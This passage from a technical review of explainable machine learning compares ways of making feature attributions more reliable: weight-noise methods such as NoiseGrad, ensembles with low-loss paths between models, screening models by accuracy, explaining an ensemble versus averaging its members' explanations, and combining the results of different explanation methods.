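Training twenty large networks to explain one prediction is often impractical. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, perturb a single trained network instead. They multiply each weight by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, explain the input with each perturbed copy, and average the results:

NG(x) = (1/M) Σₘ A(f with weights W·ηₘ, x), with ηₘ drawn from N(1, σ²I)

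NoiseGrad chooses σ, the standard deviation of the weight noise, by increasing it until the noisy copies lose about 5% of the network's accuracy above chance. A ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy is 80 percentage points above chance, so its copies should be about 86% accurate. The paper recommends ten copies. It also introduces FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the weights and the input, using less of each than when only one is perturbed.

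Their main test used handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so the background carried no information about the class. The table gives scores averaged over 256 images for gradients of a ResNet-9 network. Localization is the overlap between the highest-ranked pixels and a box around the digit. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly, so lower is better.

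| Method | Localization | Faithfulness correlation | Sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

FusionGrad reduced sensitivity to a fifth of its original value but raised the faithfulness correlation by 0.03, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.15 between images. Nishankar and colleagues later found that faithfulness correlation barely distinguishes between methods. The localization gain is more substantial, though SmoothGrad achieves most of it. None of the four measures tests whether a network trained from another seed would give a similar attribution map.

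Bykov and colleagues treat the perturbed copies as rough samples from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over the weights that are plausible given the data. They compared NoiseGrad with two more careful approximations of the posterior and found only slight visual differences between the maps, which suggests that the crude noise is good enough for its purpose. However, those approximations are also centred on one trained network, so the comparison can't show that NoiseGrad covers the solutions that training from other seeds would produce.

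NoiseGrad avoids retraining, but it may still take a lot of computation because it draws noise for every weight, and networks usually have many more weights than inputs. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more computation than SmoothGrad.

### Low-loss paths between models

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, used weight noise to get more from a small number of retrained networks. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed for the starting weights, and compared four kinds of ensemble:

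- **Plain:** independently trained networks.
- **Perturbed:** the same networks, each replaced by 50 or 100 copies with Gaussian noise added to the first layer's weights or biases.
- **Connected:** networks sampled along paths between pairs of trained networks.
- **Combined:** perturbed copies of networks sampled along those paths.

The paths depend on a property called mode connectivity. Mixing the weights of two trained networks in equal parts often gives a poor network, but it is usually possible to find a curved route between them along which the training loss stays low. Ley and colleagues used the curve

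φ(t) = (1 − t)²ω₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ω₂, for t between 0 and 1

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the weights of the two networks and θ is a bend that training adjusts to keep the loss low. Once the curve exists, each new value of t gives another network at almost no extra training cost.

The strictest measure was whether two explanations had the same top five features with the same signs. The table gives the average probability of this for SmoothGrad explanations when each ensemble starts from four trained networks.

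| Dataset | Single network | Plain | Perturbed | Connected | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 6% | 25% | 43% | 39% | 55% |
| German Credit | 1% | 9% | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| Adult Income | 29% | 48% | 54% | 53% | 61% |
| Default Credit | 0% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 57% | 75% | 76% | 82% | 83% |

Adding input noise does little for this problem. In the single-network column, SmoothGrad averaged each explanation over 50 noisy inputs, but on three datasets two networks still almost never agreed on the full list. The combined strategy did best on all five datasets, although on German Credit and Default Credit two ensembles still disagreed more than 80% of the time.

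With plain gradients, the combined strategy required training far fewer networks. On HELOC, a plain ensemble needed twelve networks to reach about 40% agreement, while the combined strategy needed only two. On Adult Income, the number needed to pass 60% fell from twenty to four. The computation needed to produce an explanation doesn't fall in the same way, because it still involves running all the perturbed copies.

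The strategies were less reliable for DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. On German Credit, connected ensembles agreed 22% of the time, compared with 27% for plain ones.

### Whether nearby models can replace retraining

Suppose each of the bank's models is linear, with a weight of 1 on either income or the debt ratio and 0 on the other. Multiplying an income model's weights by random factors with mean 1 gives an average weight of 1 on income and leaves the debt-ratio weight at 0 in every copy. Adding zero-mean noise would give some copies a small debt-ratio weight, but the average weights would still be 1 and 0. Neither kind of noise, however large, would reveal that half of all seeds produce debt-ratio models.

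Paths between models can't reveal the other kind of model either, unless the ensemble already contains both kinds. If the bank connects an income model to a debt-ratio model by a straight line, the average attribution along the line is 0.5 for each feature, the same as the average of the two endpoints. If it connects two income models, every point on the line is an income model. With four independently trained models, the average income score has a standard deviation of 0.25 across ensembles, whether or not the bank adds noise and paths.

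Real networks did gain from these strategies, so much of the disagreement between them is probably finer than a choice between two features. Weight noise can smooth out small fluctuations in slope, much as SmoothGrad does. The connection is close for biases. If a network's first layer computes Wx + b, adding noise δ to the input gives

W(x + δ) + b = Wx + (b + Wδ)

which is the same as adding noise Wδ to the biases. The DeepSHAP results fit this interpretation. DeepSHAP compares the input with background samples and should depend less on local slopes, and weight noise improved agreement less for DeepSHAP than for SmoothGrad on four of the five datasets. On HELOC, the gain over plain ensembles was 5 percentage points for DeepSHAP and 18 for SmoothGrad.

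Ley and colleagues say that weight noise shrinks the set of models to one whose gradients vary less. This makes explanations more repeatable, but it is almost the opposite of exploring the variety of possible models. Their scores also compare ensembles only with others of the same kind. Combined ensembles of four networks could give explanations that closely match each other but differ from the average over hundreds of independently trained networks, just as SHAP with K-Means backgrounds gives repeatable estimates of a different quantity. Comparing the averages that need less computation with a large plain average would show whether this happens, and the 1,000 networks per dataset would be enough to do it.

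In their independent retraining experiments, Ley and colleagues fixed the architecture and training settings for each dataset, although they found that a wide range of settings gave nearly the same accuracy. They also left out techniques such as dropout and weight decay, which might have made the explanations less variable. An average over 1,000 seeds is therefore a precise estimate for only one combination of architecture and training settings, and another combination with equal accuracy could give a different average.

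### Which models belong in the average

A badly trained model can distort an average, so it makes sense to check accuracy first. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, made this a formal step in a framework called PCS, for predictability, computability and stability. An analyst defines a set Λ of reasonable models and keeps only those whose prediction error is below a threshold τ:

Λ* = {λ in Λ : error of model λ < τ}

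The analyst then recomputes the result of interest for each remaining model and for perturbed versions of the data. Rewolinski and Yu compare this to combining the opinions of good doctors about a serious illness (*PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, 2025).

The accuracy threshold is a judgement and can be arbitrary on small datasets. Ley and colleagues discarded networks whose accuracy was more than 1% below the average. The German Credit test set has 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people. They report similar overall trends with and without this filter. NoiseGrad, by contrast, is designed to average over perturbed copies of the model that such a filter would usually reject.

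The choice of models to consider probably matters more than the threshold. Yu and Kumbier argue that a stability analysis is only as reliable as its perturbations, which should cover the full range of defensible choices and not just random seeds. In an example from Rewolinski and Yu, graduate students cleaned the same medical dataset with guidance from a clinician and made widely varying decisions about missing and inconsistent entries. The resulting uncertainty in predictive performance was comparable to that from bootstrapping each cleaned dataset (resampling its records with replacement).

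Attributions from different models also need a common scale before they are averaged. If one model gives income a score of 1 and the debt ratio 0, while another gives them 0 and 10, the averages are 0.5 and 5, and the second model determines the ranking. Yu and Kumbier say more generally that results from different models have to be comparable before they are combined. Dividing each attribution vector by the sum of its absolute values is a simple fix, but it discards the difference in how strongly the models respond.

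Another decision is whether to include models whose predictions differ from the outcome being explained. Black and colleagues average every network's gradient towards the label that most of the ensemble predicted. If fifteen of twenty networks predict "refuse" for Alice, the explanation of that result also includes the five that predict "approve". This is reasonable for describing the training procedure, but it's a strange way to justify the decision to Alice.

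An analyst can also combine the screened models without averaging. *A stability-driven protocol for drug response interpretable prediction (staDRIP)* (2020) describes a search for genes and proteins that predict how cancer cells respond to 24 drugs. For each drug, the protocol refits each accurate type of model to bootstrap samples and counts how often the model selects each feature. It then keeps only the features that are among the ten most stable for every type of model.

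Taking the intersection of the models' top features is much stricter than averaging. For the bank's income and debt-ratio models, the average gives both features 0.5, while the intersection is empty. An empty list is correct if someone wants features that every good model needs, but it would be misleading as a list of what predicts default, because both features do.

### Repeatability without faithfulness

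As Ley and colleagues added more noise to the first layer, the explanations of different perturbed networks often kept becoming more similar even after test accuracy had started to fall. Tuning the noise for agreement alone would therefore favor more consistent explanations from worse models. Ley and colleagues avoided this by limiting the loss of accuracy to 1%.

Training networks to agree carries the same risk. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations for EHR data*, trained ensembles of ten networks together with a discriminator, a further network that tries to identify which member produced an explanation. The members minimise

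Σᵢ CE(mᵢ(x), y) − β·CE(D(Eᵢ(x)), i)

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. The first term penalises member mᵢ for predicting the label y badly. The second rewards it when the discriminator D cannot tell that explanation Eᵢ came from member i, and β sets the balance between the two.

Consistency, measured with the same kind of score as in their X-ray study, rose on all six tasks. On a diabetes classification task it rose from 0.59 for single networks to 0.94, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.3%. On a breast cancer dataset, consistency rose from 0.12 to 0.45 and accuracy fell from 91.8% to 87.4%. Watson and colleagues consider the accuracy losses slight and worth accepting. This is hard to agree with for the diabetes task, where a loss of nearly 11 percentage points would put the ensemble outside any reasonable Rashomon set. The ensemble also no longer estimates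 the average explanation under ordinary training, because the extra term changes what the networks learn.

The explanations may still be faithful to these new models, and Watson and colleagues found no sign that they were less faithful. They had earlier compared architectures and found only weak correlations between consistency and two measures of explanation quality, 0.4 for infidelity and −0.3 for sensitivity. Higher infidelity is worse, so the more consistent architectures had, if anything, slightly less faithful explanations. The comparison covered only a handful of architectures, so the direction may be due to chance.

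A stronger test requires inputs whose important parts are known in advance. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, built nine such tasks from simulated points, handwritten digits and measurements of breast cancer cells. Each input was a bag of 250 items, and the label depended on which kinds of item the bag contained. The networks combined the items into a prediction, weighting each item by an attention score. The researchers measured how well these scores ranked important items above unimportant ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, and called an explanation bad if it scored below 0.65.

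Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the explanations. In the simplest task with simulated points, all the networks reached 100% accuracy on the validation data. Yet for one configuration, the quality of the best and worst explanations differed by 0.74, so at least one network ranked the important items mostly below the unimportant ones. Accuracy and explanation quality were clearly correlated in only two of the nine tasks. Screening models by accuracy is still sensible, but it doesn't reliably remove those with misleading attention.

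Averaging the attention scores of 20 networks with the same configuration eliminated bad explanations in six tasks. The other three tasks appear below, along with ensembles that mixed several configurations.

| Task | Single networks | 20 networks, one configuration | 20 networks, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points, any important item | 5.3% bad | 5.3% bad | 0% bad |
| Simulated points, two kinds required | 69.3% bad | 32.0% bad | 15.3% bad |
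| Digits, two kinds required | 12.3% bad | 5.3% bad | 6.0% bad |

Averaging works when most networks have good explanations and a few go wrong in different ways. If a configuration usually leads to poor attention, a larger ensemble only makes the poor result more consistent. Haab and colleagues found that single-configuration ensembles failed badly for some configurations, though the averages in the table don't show this. Mixing configurations protects against choosing a bad one, which supports Yu and Kumbier's advice to vary more than the seed.

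These scores measure whether attention identifies the items that matter in the task, which are not always the ones the network uses. In the simplest task, one important item is enough to determine the label, so a network could attend to only a few of the important items and still be right every time. Its attention would score badly even though it described the network accurately. For the tasks that averaging did not fix, Haab and colleagues suspect that the networks' attention scores agreed too little for the mean to be useful. They suggest replacing the mean with a majority vote on which items are important, but had not yet tested this.

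## Explaining an ensemble versus averaging its members' explanations

A bank with B models can explain each one and average the explanations. It can also average the models' predictions first and explain the resulting ensemble,

F(x) = (1/B) Σ_b f_b(x)

For gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, explaining the ensemble's averaged prediction usually gives the same result as averaging its members' explanations. The results differ for some measures of a feature's overall importance, and Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, found that averaging the predictions first is generally more accurate.

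### Attributions that are linear in the model

An attribution method A is linear in the model if, for any models f and g and any numbers a and b,

A(af + bg, x) = a·A(f, x) + b·A(g, x)

Giving each of the B models a weight of 1/B shows that the explanation of the ensemble equals the average of its members' explanations.

Signed gradients are linear because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path and multiplies by x − x′, and neither the path nor the multiplier depends on the model. In SHAP, each v(S) is an average prediction, and the weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the number of features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) includes proofs of linearity for Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt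 and colleagues also proved it for Shapley values and checked it on ensembles of 10 to 100 neural networks. Explaining the ensemble and averaging its members' explanations gave results that agreed to five decimal places.

Because of linearity, the average attribution of 0.5 for each feature exactly describes the ensemble of the bank's ten income models and ten debt-ratio models, even though it describes none of the twenty individually. If the bank decides loans by the averaged score, this explanation is faithful, and paying down her debt would change Alice's result.

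The equality can also save memory. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose weights follow a probability distribution, so the prediction is an average over many sampled networks. They proved the equality for gradients, Integrated Gradients and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network. Explaining the averaged prediction directly requires holding every sampled network in memory, but explaining the networks one at a time and averaging the results gives the same explanation without holding them all at once.

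Explaining the members separately also shows how much they disagree. On the Adult census data, Shaikhina and colleagues found that the variance of exact Shapley values between models was more than five times as high for inputs on which the models' predictions varied unusually widely. This is partly because a model's Shapley values sum to its prediction minus the background average, so if the predictions differ a lot, at least some of the Shapley values must differ too.

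### Shared output scale, reference input and background

The two orders agree only if every explanation uses the same output scale, reference input and background data. The output scale is easy to overlook because many classifiers compute log-odds and then convert them to a probability. Suppose one model gives Alice log-odds of default of 0, which is a probability of 50%. The slope of its log-odds is 1 for her debt ratio and 0 for her loan's duration. Another model gives her log-odds of 4, a probability of 98%, with a slope of 0 for the debt ratio and 1 for duration. The average log-odds gradient is 0.5 for each feature.

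However, ensembles often average probabilities. This ensemble gives Alice a probability of 74%, and the gradient of its log-odds is 0.65 for the debt ratio and 0.05 for duration. The gradient for duration is small because the second model's probability is already so close to 1 that it barely changes with duration. If we explained probabilities instead of log-odds for both the members and the ensemble, averaging before or after explaining would again give the same result.

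Differences in background data can cause a smaller discrepancy. Suppose two linear models put weights of 0.04 and 0.02 on Alice's debt ratio of 45, and each uses its own training sample as background, with mean ratios of 28 and 32. Their SHAP values are 0.04 × 17 = 0.68 and 0.02 × 13 = 0.26, which average 0.47. The ensemble's weight is 0.03, so its SHAP value against the pooled mean of 30 is 0.03 × 15 = 0.45. This discrepancy is likely with bagging, which trains each model on a different bootstrap sample, if the software takes the background from the training data.

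Even with sampled Kernel SHAP estimates, explaining the ensemble gives exactly the same result as averaging its members' explanations if all the explanations use the same background rows and coalitions, because the regression is linear in the model's outputs. With separate samples, the two results differ by sampling error. LIME's default feature selection is not linear, so its two results can differ even with identical samples.

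Some newer methods require the ensemble's members to have more in common. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows a path that accounts for how features cause one another, and it is linear only if all members share a causal graph and the same relationships between features. According to the paper, an ensemble trained on one dataset satisfies this automatically, since the graph describes the data and not the models. Re-estimating the relationships on each member's bootstrap sample would break this condition.

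### Opposite slopes

Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the equality. Suppose a lender's data contains the same quantity twice, as x and z. One model predicts 3x and another predicts 6z − 3x. They give every applicant the same prediction, but their slopes for x are +3 and −3.

The averaged model is 3z, which has a slope of 0 for x and 3 for z. Averaging the signed slopes gives the same values. The mean absolute slope is 3 for both features, which makes x look as important as z even though the ensemble's output does not depend on x. Training more models of both kinds would not remove this discrepancy.

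Squaring the slopes has a similar effect because their variance across models adds to the score, as it does across noisy inputs in SmoothGrad-Squared. The same issue affects global SHAP importance, the mean absolute SHAP value over a dataset. Computing it for each model and averaging the results generally gives larger scores than computing it for the ensemble.

Both answers are valid. The mean absolute slope measures how strongly a typical model responds to x, while the slope of the averaged model measures how the ensemble responds. If the ensemble has refused an applicant, only the second is useful to them.

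### Permutation importance in random forests

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values between records and measures how much the prediction error rises. For a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, some software packages measure the rise for each tree and average the results, while others measure it for the whole forest. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) proved in *MDA for random forests* that this choice can change what the importance score estimates, even with unlimited data.

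Suppose the outcome equals a feature x with variance σ², and every tree predicts it exactly. Shuffling replaces x with an unrelated value x′, so a tree's expected squared error rises to E[(x − x′)²] = 2σ². If every tree gets its own shuffle, the forest averages over many values of x′, so its prediction approaches the mean of x and its expected squared error approaches σ².

The factor of two depends as much on the shuffling as on the order of averaging. The widely used package scikit-learn applies one shuffle to the entire forest, and its score tends to 2σ², the same limit as the average over trees. When features are independent, the factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking. When they are correlated and interact, the two limits can give different rankings.

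### Importance in the population

Paillard and colleagues consider a question that scientists often ask, which is how much a feature helps to predict an outcome in the population. They focus on two measures. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, is the increase in error when the feature is unavailable:

LOCOⱼ = R(f*₋ⱼ) − R(f*)

Here R is the expected prediction error, f* is the best possible predictor, and f*₋ⱼ is the best predictor that does not use feature j. In practice, researchers train one model with the feature and another without it and compare their errors on test data.

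*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes the other measure, SAGE. It applies the Shapley formula to prediction error instead of a single prediction, so v(S) is the reduction in error from knowing the features in S. *iSAGE* (2023) explains that if the features are independent, the scores sum to the model's total improvement over always predicting the mean.

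The measures treat redundant features differently. If income and the debt ratio carry the same information, LOCO gives both a score of zero, because removing either one does not worsen the model's predictions. SAGE divides the credit between them. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE may credit a feature that the model does not use, simply because it is correlated with an important one.

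No one can observe f*, so researchers substitute a trained model, which has some excess error, R(f) − R(f*). In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) derived confidence intervals for measures like LOCO by assuming that this excess becomes negligible as the sample grows. They require the distance between the trained model and f* to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records.

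Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible models meet this condition. They cite theory in which the distance for neural networks with d features shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)). With 20 features, 10,000 times as much data would reduce the distance by only about a third, but the condition requires it to fall to less than a tenth of its original size. Real data often has simpler structure than the theory allows for. They acknowledge that this might help, but think it is unlikely to help enough.

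### Why averaging importance scores preserves the bias

Without the fast-convergence assumption, the error in an estimated LOCO score is

estimated LOCOⱼ − true LOCOⱼ = E₋ⱼ − E + (terms of order 1/√n)

where E is the excess error of the full model and E₋ⱼ that of the model trained without feature j. The last terms come from using a finite test set. If the models in an ensemble each have about the same E₋ⱼ − E, averaging their LOCO scores leaves that difference in place. Averaging the predictions first can reduce it, because an ensemble usually has a smaller excess error than its members.

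Suppose, for example, that a borrower's outcome is the debt ratio plus noise, where the ratio has variance 1 and is independent of all other features. The ideal model gives the ratio a weight of 1. Trained models give it a weight w with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.2. A model without the ratio can do no better than predict the mean outcome, and I assume for simplicity that it does so.

Dropping the ratio then raises the error by 1 − (1 − w)², which averages 0.8 instead of the true value of 1. Adding more models does not change this average.

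Now suppose the bank averages the predictions of ten models whose weights have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the averaged weight is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 0.11, so the ensemble's LOCO score is 0.89 on average. The bias falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

Paillard and colleagues state this as a general result for squared-error loss. If the B models' predictions have correlation r, then

error of the ensemble's LOCO = [r + (1 − r)/B] × error of the averaged LOCO + (terms of order 1/√n)

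With r = 0.5 and B = 10, the factor is 0.55. This is the same factor by which averaging reduces variance, so ensembles of diverse models gain the most. (The last line of the proof prints it as 1 + (1 − r)/B, an evident misprint, since that would make the ensemble worse.)

The result needs a condition that the proposition leaves out. Excess error consists of squared bias and variance, and averaging predictions reduces only the variance. The factor therefore applies to the whole error only if the models with and without the feature have the same squared bias. Suppose the squared bias and variance are 0.03 and 0.03 with the feature, and 0.01 and 0.05 without it. Both excess errors are 0.06, so the averaged LOCO score is unbiased. Ensembling ten models with r = 0.5 changes the excess errors to 0.0465 and 0.0375, which introduces a bias of −0.009. Ensembling first is therefore not guaranteed to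 help for every feature, and experiments are needed to show whether it usually does.

Neither explaining the ensemble nor averaging its members' explanations removes a bias that all the models share. Golchian and Wright deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines, filled the gaps with each feature's mean, and averaged importance scores over 15 refitted models. The average drastically underestimated the importance of alcohol, one of the strongest predictors of a wine's quality. In their simulations, more refits narrowed the confidence intervals but left the bias almost unchanged.

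### Simulations with known importance

Paillard and colleagues tested both orders on three standard simulated datasets with 20 features each, most of them irrelevant or nearly so. In one, called Friedman 1, the outcome depends on five features:

Y = 10·sin(πX₀X₁) + 20(X₂ − 0.5)² + 10X₃ + 5X₄ + noise

The noise had the same variance as the signal. The experiments used random forests and small neural networks, and varied either the bootstrap sample or the random choices made in training. Each experiment was repeated 100 times. The true importance of each feature came from a run with 100,000 records.

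Explaining the ensemble gave a lower mean squared error than averaging its members' explanations, for both LOCO and SAGE and for both neural networks and forests. It also generally separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The gain was larger when the models were trained on different bootstrap samples than when they differed only in their random choices. When only the random choices differed, neural networks gained more than forests, probably because their starting weights affect them more.

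The most informative experiment split the error for neural networks into squared bias and variance. Averaging the members' importance scores sometimes gave lower variance than explaining the ensemble, but its larger bias made the total error higher. Comparing the two procedures only by how much their scores vary could therefore favor the less accurate one. However, the rankings from explaining the ensemble agreed more closely across different splits of the data.

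The advantage persisted with 100 features and larger networks. With TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, ensembling before explaining also reduced the error in the scores, but both procedures identified the relevant features almost perfectly.

Researchers ran a test on real expression data for 50 genes from 572 breast cancer patients. Ten of the genes were established drivers of the cancer's subtype, and the researchers shuffled the other 40 between patients to make them uninformative. The ensemble's LOCO ranking recovered the drivers sooner. This test is easier than real gene selection, where irrelevant genes are often correlated with the drivers.

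### Measures that gain little from ensembling first

Conditional feature importance replaces a feature with values drawn from its distribution given the other features, and measures how much the same model's error rises. For this measure, Paillard and colleagues found a negligible difference between explaining an ensemble and averaging its members' explanations. They found almost no difference for permutation importance. The ensembles predicted much better than their members, but this barely improved the importance scores.

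The debt-ratio example shows why. Replacing the ratio with an unrelated value raises the expected squared error from (1 − w)² to 1 + w², with the same noise term added to each. The difference is 2w, which is linear in the weight, so the average of the models' scores equals the score of the averaged model.

| Measure | True value | Average of ten models' scores | Score of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
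| LOCO | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Conditional or permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two replacement measures coincide here because the ratio is independent of the other features. Real models are rarely this simple, but the example suggests the choice of importance measure can matter more than the order of averaging. One difficulty with conditional importance is that it requires estimating the distribution of each feature given the others.

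### Blood proteins and body mass index

The largest application used data from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Paillard and colleagues selected the 50 blood plasma proteins, out of 2,922, with the strongest linear associations with body mass index. They then trained ten gradient-boosted tree models to predict body mass index from these proteins, using different settings and different bootstrap samples. The ensemble explained 62% of the variance in body mass index (R² = 0.62), compared with an average of 54% for the individual models.

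With LOCO, both explaining the ensemble and averaging the individual models' scores identified proteins with well-known links to body fat, such as leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. The ensemble's scores also showed clear importance for IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins whose levels fall as insulin and fat mass rise, but the error bars on the averaged scores for these two proteins largely overlapped zero. SAGE showed a similar pattern, particularly for IGFBP-1.

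The result is biologically plausible, but there is no known true ranking to compare it with. The error bars show one standard deviation across five folds that share most of their training data, so they are not confidence intervals. The comparison may also favor ensembling. The models' learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1, and boosted trees often overfit at the upper end of that range, so some members were probably poor. Ensembling would have helped less with ten well-tuned models.

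Earlier methods such as the Rashomon Importance Distribution combine importance scores from many accurate models. Paillard and colleagues present their result as a reason to combine the models' predictions instead. This is good advice for estimating LOCO or SAGE in a population, but the choice makes no difference for Integrated Gradients, for which they show that explaining the averaged prediction gives the same attribution as averaging the members' explanations.

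### Population importance and the deployed model

The advice also doesn't help to explain a single deployed model. A model's excess error biases estimates of importance in the population, but an explanation of that model's decisions has to account for its mistakes. If the bank refused Alice using one of its income models, her refusal depends entirely on income. Income's LOCO score in the population would still be zero if the debt ratio carried the same information.

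Better prediction does not necessarily make attributions more informative about the world either. LOCO has one true value because it depends only on the lowest achievable errors. Attributions also depend on a model's behavior on unusual inputs, where equally accurate models can differ. For example, the models 3x and 6z − 3x give the same predictions when x = z but different ones otherwise.

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained 60 models, ten for each of six network architectures, to predict how authentic people judge AI-generated images to be. Averaging all 60 predictions gave a typical error of 6.04 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 7.01 for the best architecture. They also masked parts of each image and recorded how the predicted rating changed. On average, the resulting maps were almost uncorrelated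 between architectures, except for two closely related architectures, whose maps had a correlation of 0.35.

Masking measures a difference between two predictions, so it is linear in the model, and the ensemble's map should be close to the average of these conflicting maps. The ensemble's map took several hours to compute for a single image because every mask had to go through all 60 models. It describes the ensemble, but because the architectures disagree, it is weak evidence of which parts of the image people relied on.

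## Combining the results of different explanation methods

A bank can also keep one model, explain its refusal of Alice's application with several methods, and combine the results into a consensus explanation. All the scores then describe the same model and applicant, but their average may not estimate any clearly defined quantity, because the methods often measure different things.

### How often methods disagree

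Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. Most considered explanations to be in conflict when the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, which is a problem for averaging them.

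The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey summarize this comparison with a single median correlation, but the results varied too much for one figure to describe them:

- **Criminal defendants (seven features):** for a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
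- **News articles:** most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- **Photographs:** LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Sampling error probably explains little of this, because the researchers increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much, and they evaluated all 128 coalitions for the defendants.

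On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. A linear model shows why. Suppose each point of debt-to-income ratio adds 0.04 to the log-odds of default and each late payment adds 0.5. Alice has a ratio of 45 and one late payment, while the background means are 30 and 0.9.

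| Method | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or SmoothGrad | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| SHAP, or Integrated Gradients from the background mean | 0.04 × 15 = 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

The four methods rank different features first, but all of them are exactly right, so there is no error for averaging to remove. The gradient measures the effect of increasing a feature by one unit, while SHAP measures how far Alice's own value moved her score from the average.

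### Normalizing and averaging

In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) rescale each explanation so that its scores sum to one, then average the explanations. In the linear example, the gradient scores become 0.07 and 0.93, and the SHAP scores become 0.92 and 0.08. The mean is about 0.50 for each feature.

This tie depends on the units. If the bank records Alice's debt ratio as 0.45 instead of 45 and adjusts the weight to match, the gradient for the ratio rises from 0.04 to 4, but the ratio's SHAP value stays at 0.60. The ratio's mean score rises from 0.50 to 0.91, although the predictions don't change.

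The choice of normalization can also change the top feature. *MESD* (2026), a method for measuring whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, divides each list of scores by the sum of their absolute values before taking a weighted average. Other options are to divide by the largest score, rescale each list to run from 0 to 1 (min-max scaling), or replace the scores with ranks. The table applies these normalizations to two invented explanations of a loan refusal.

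| Feature | SHAP | LIME | Mean, each list sums to 1 | Mean, largest score is 1 | Mean, min-max | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.35** | 0.70 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Credit amount | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | **0.75** | **0.74** | **1.5** |
| Loan duration | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Credit history | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Employment | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 4.5 |

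Savings comes first under one rule, second under two others and third when the lists are combined by rank. The SHAP list is concentrated on a few features, while the LIME list is more spread out. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* measures this concentration with the participation ratio, (Σ|vᵢ|)²/Σvᵢ², which is roughly the number of features that contribute substantially to the explanation. The ratio is 2.2 for the SHAP list and 4.7 for the LIME list. Scaling both lists to sum to one favors the top feature of the more concentrated list. Dividing each list by its largest score removes that advantage.

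Min-max scaling also distorts scores that have signs. It turns scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 into 1, 0.5 and 0, so the feature that counted most in the applicant's favor appears irrelevant.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that, for a real credit-risk model, LIME ranked home ownership first while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The paper concludes that averaging conflicting rankings produces only an artefact of the normalization. This seems right about the order, but the two methods shared eight of their top ten features, and a user could reasonably report those eight without ranking them.

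### Whether the errors cancel

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging with an argument borrowed from ensembles of predictive models. Let E₁ to E_J be the normalized explanations from J methods, Ē their mean, and T the true explanation. Then

(1/J) Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − T‖² = ‖Ē − T‖² + (1/J) Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖²

The left side is the average error of the methods. The last term is never negative, so the error of the mean cannot exceed the average error.

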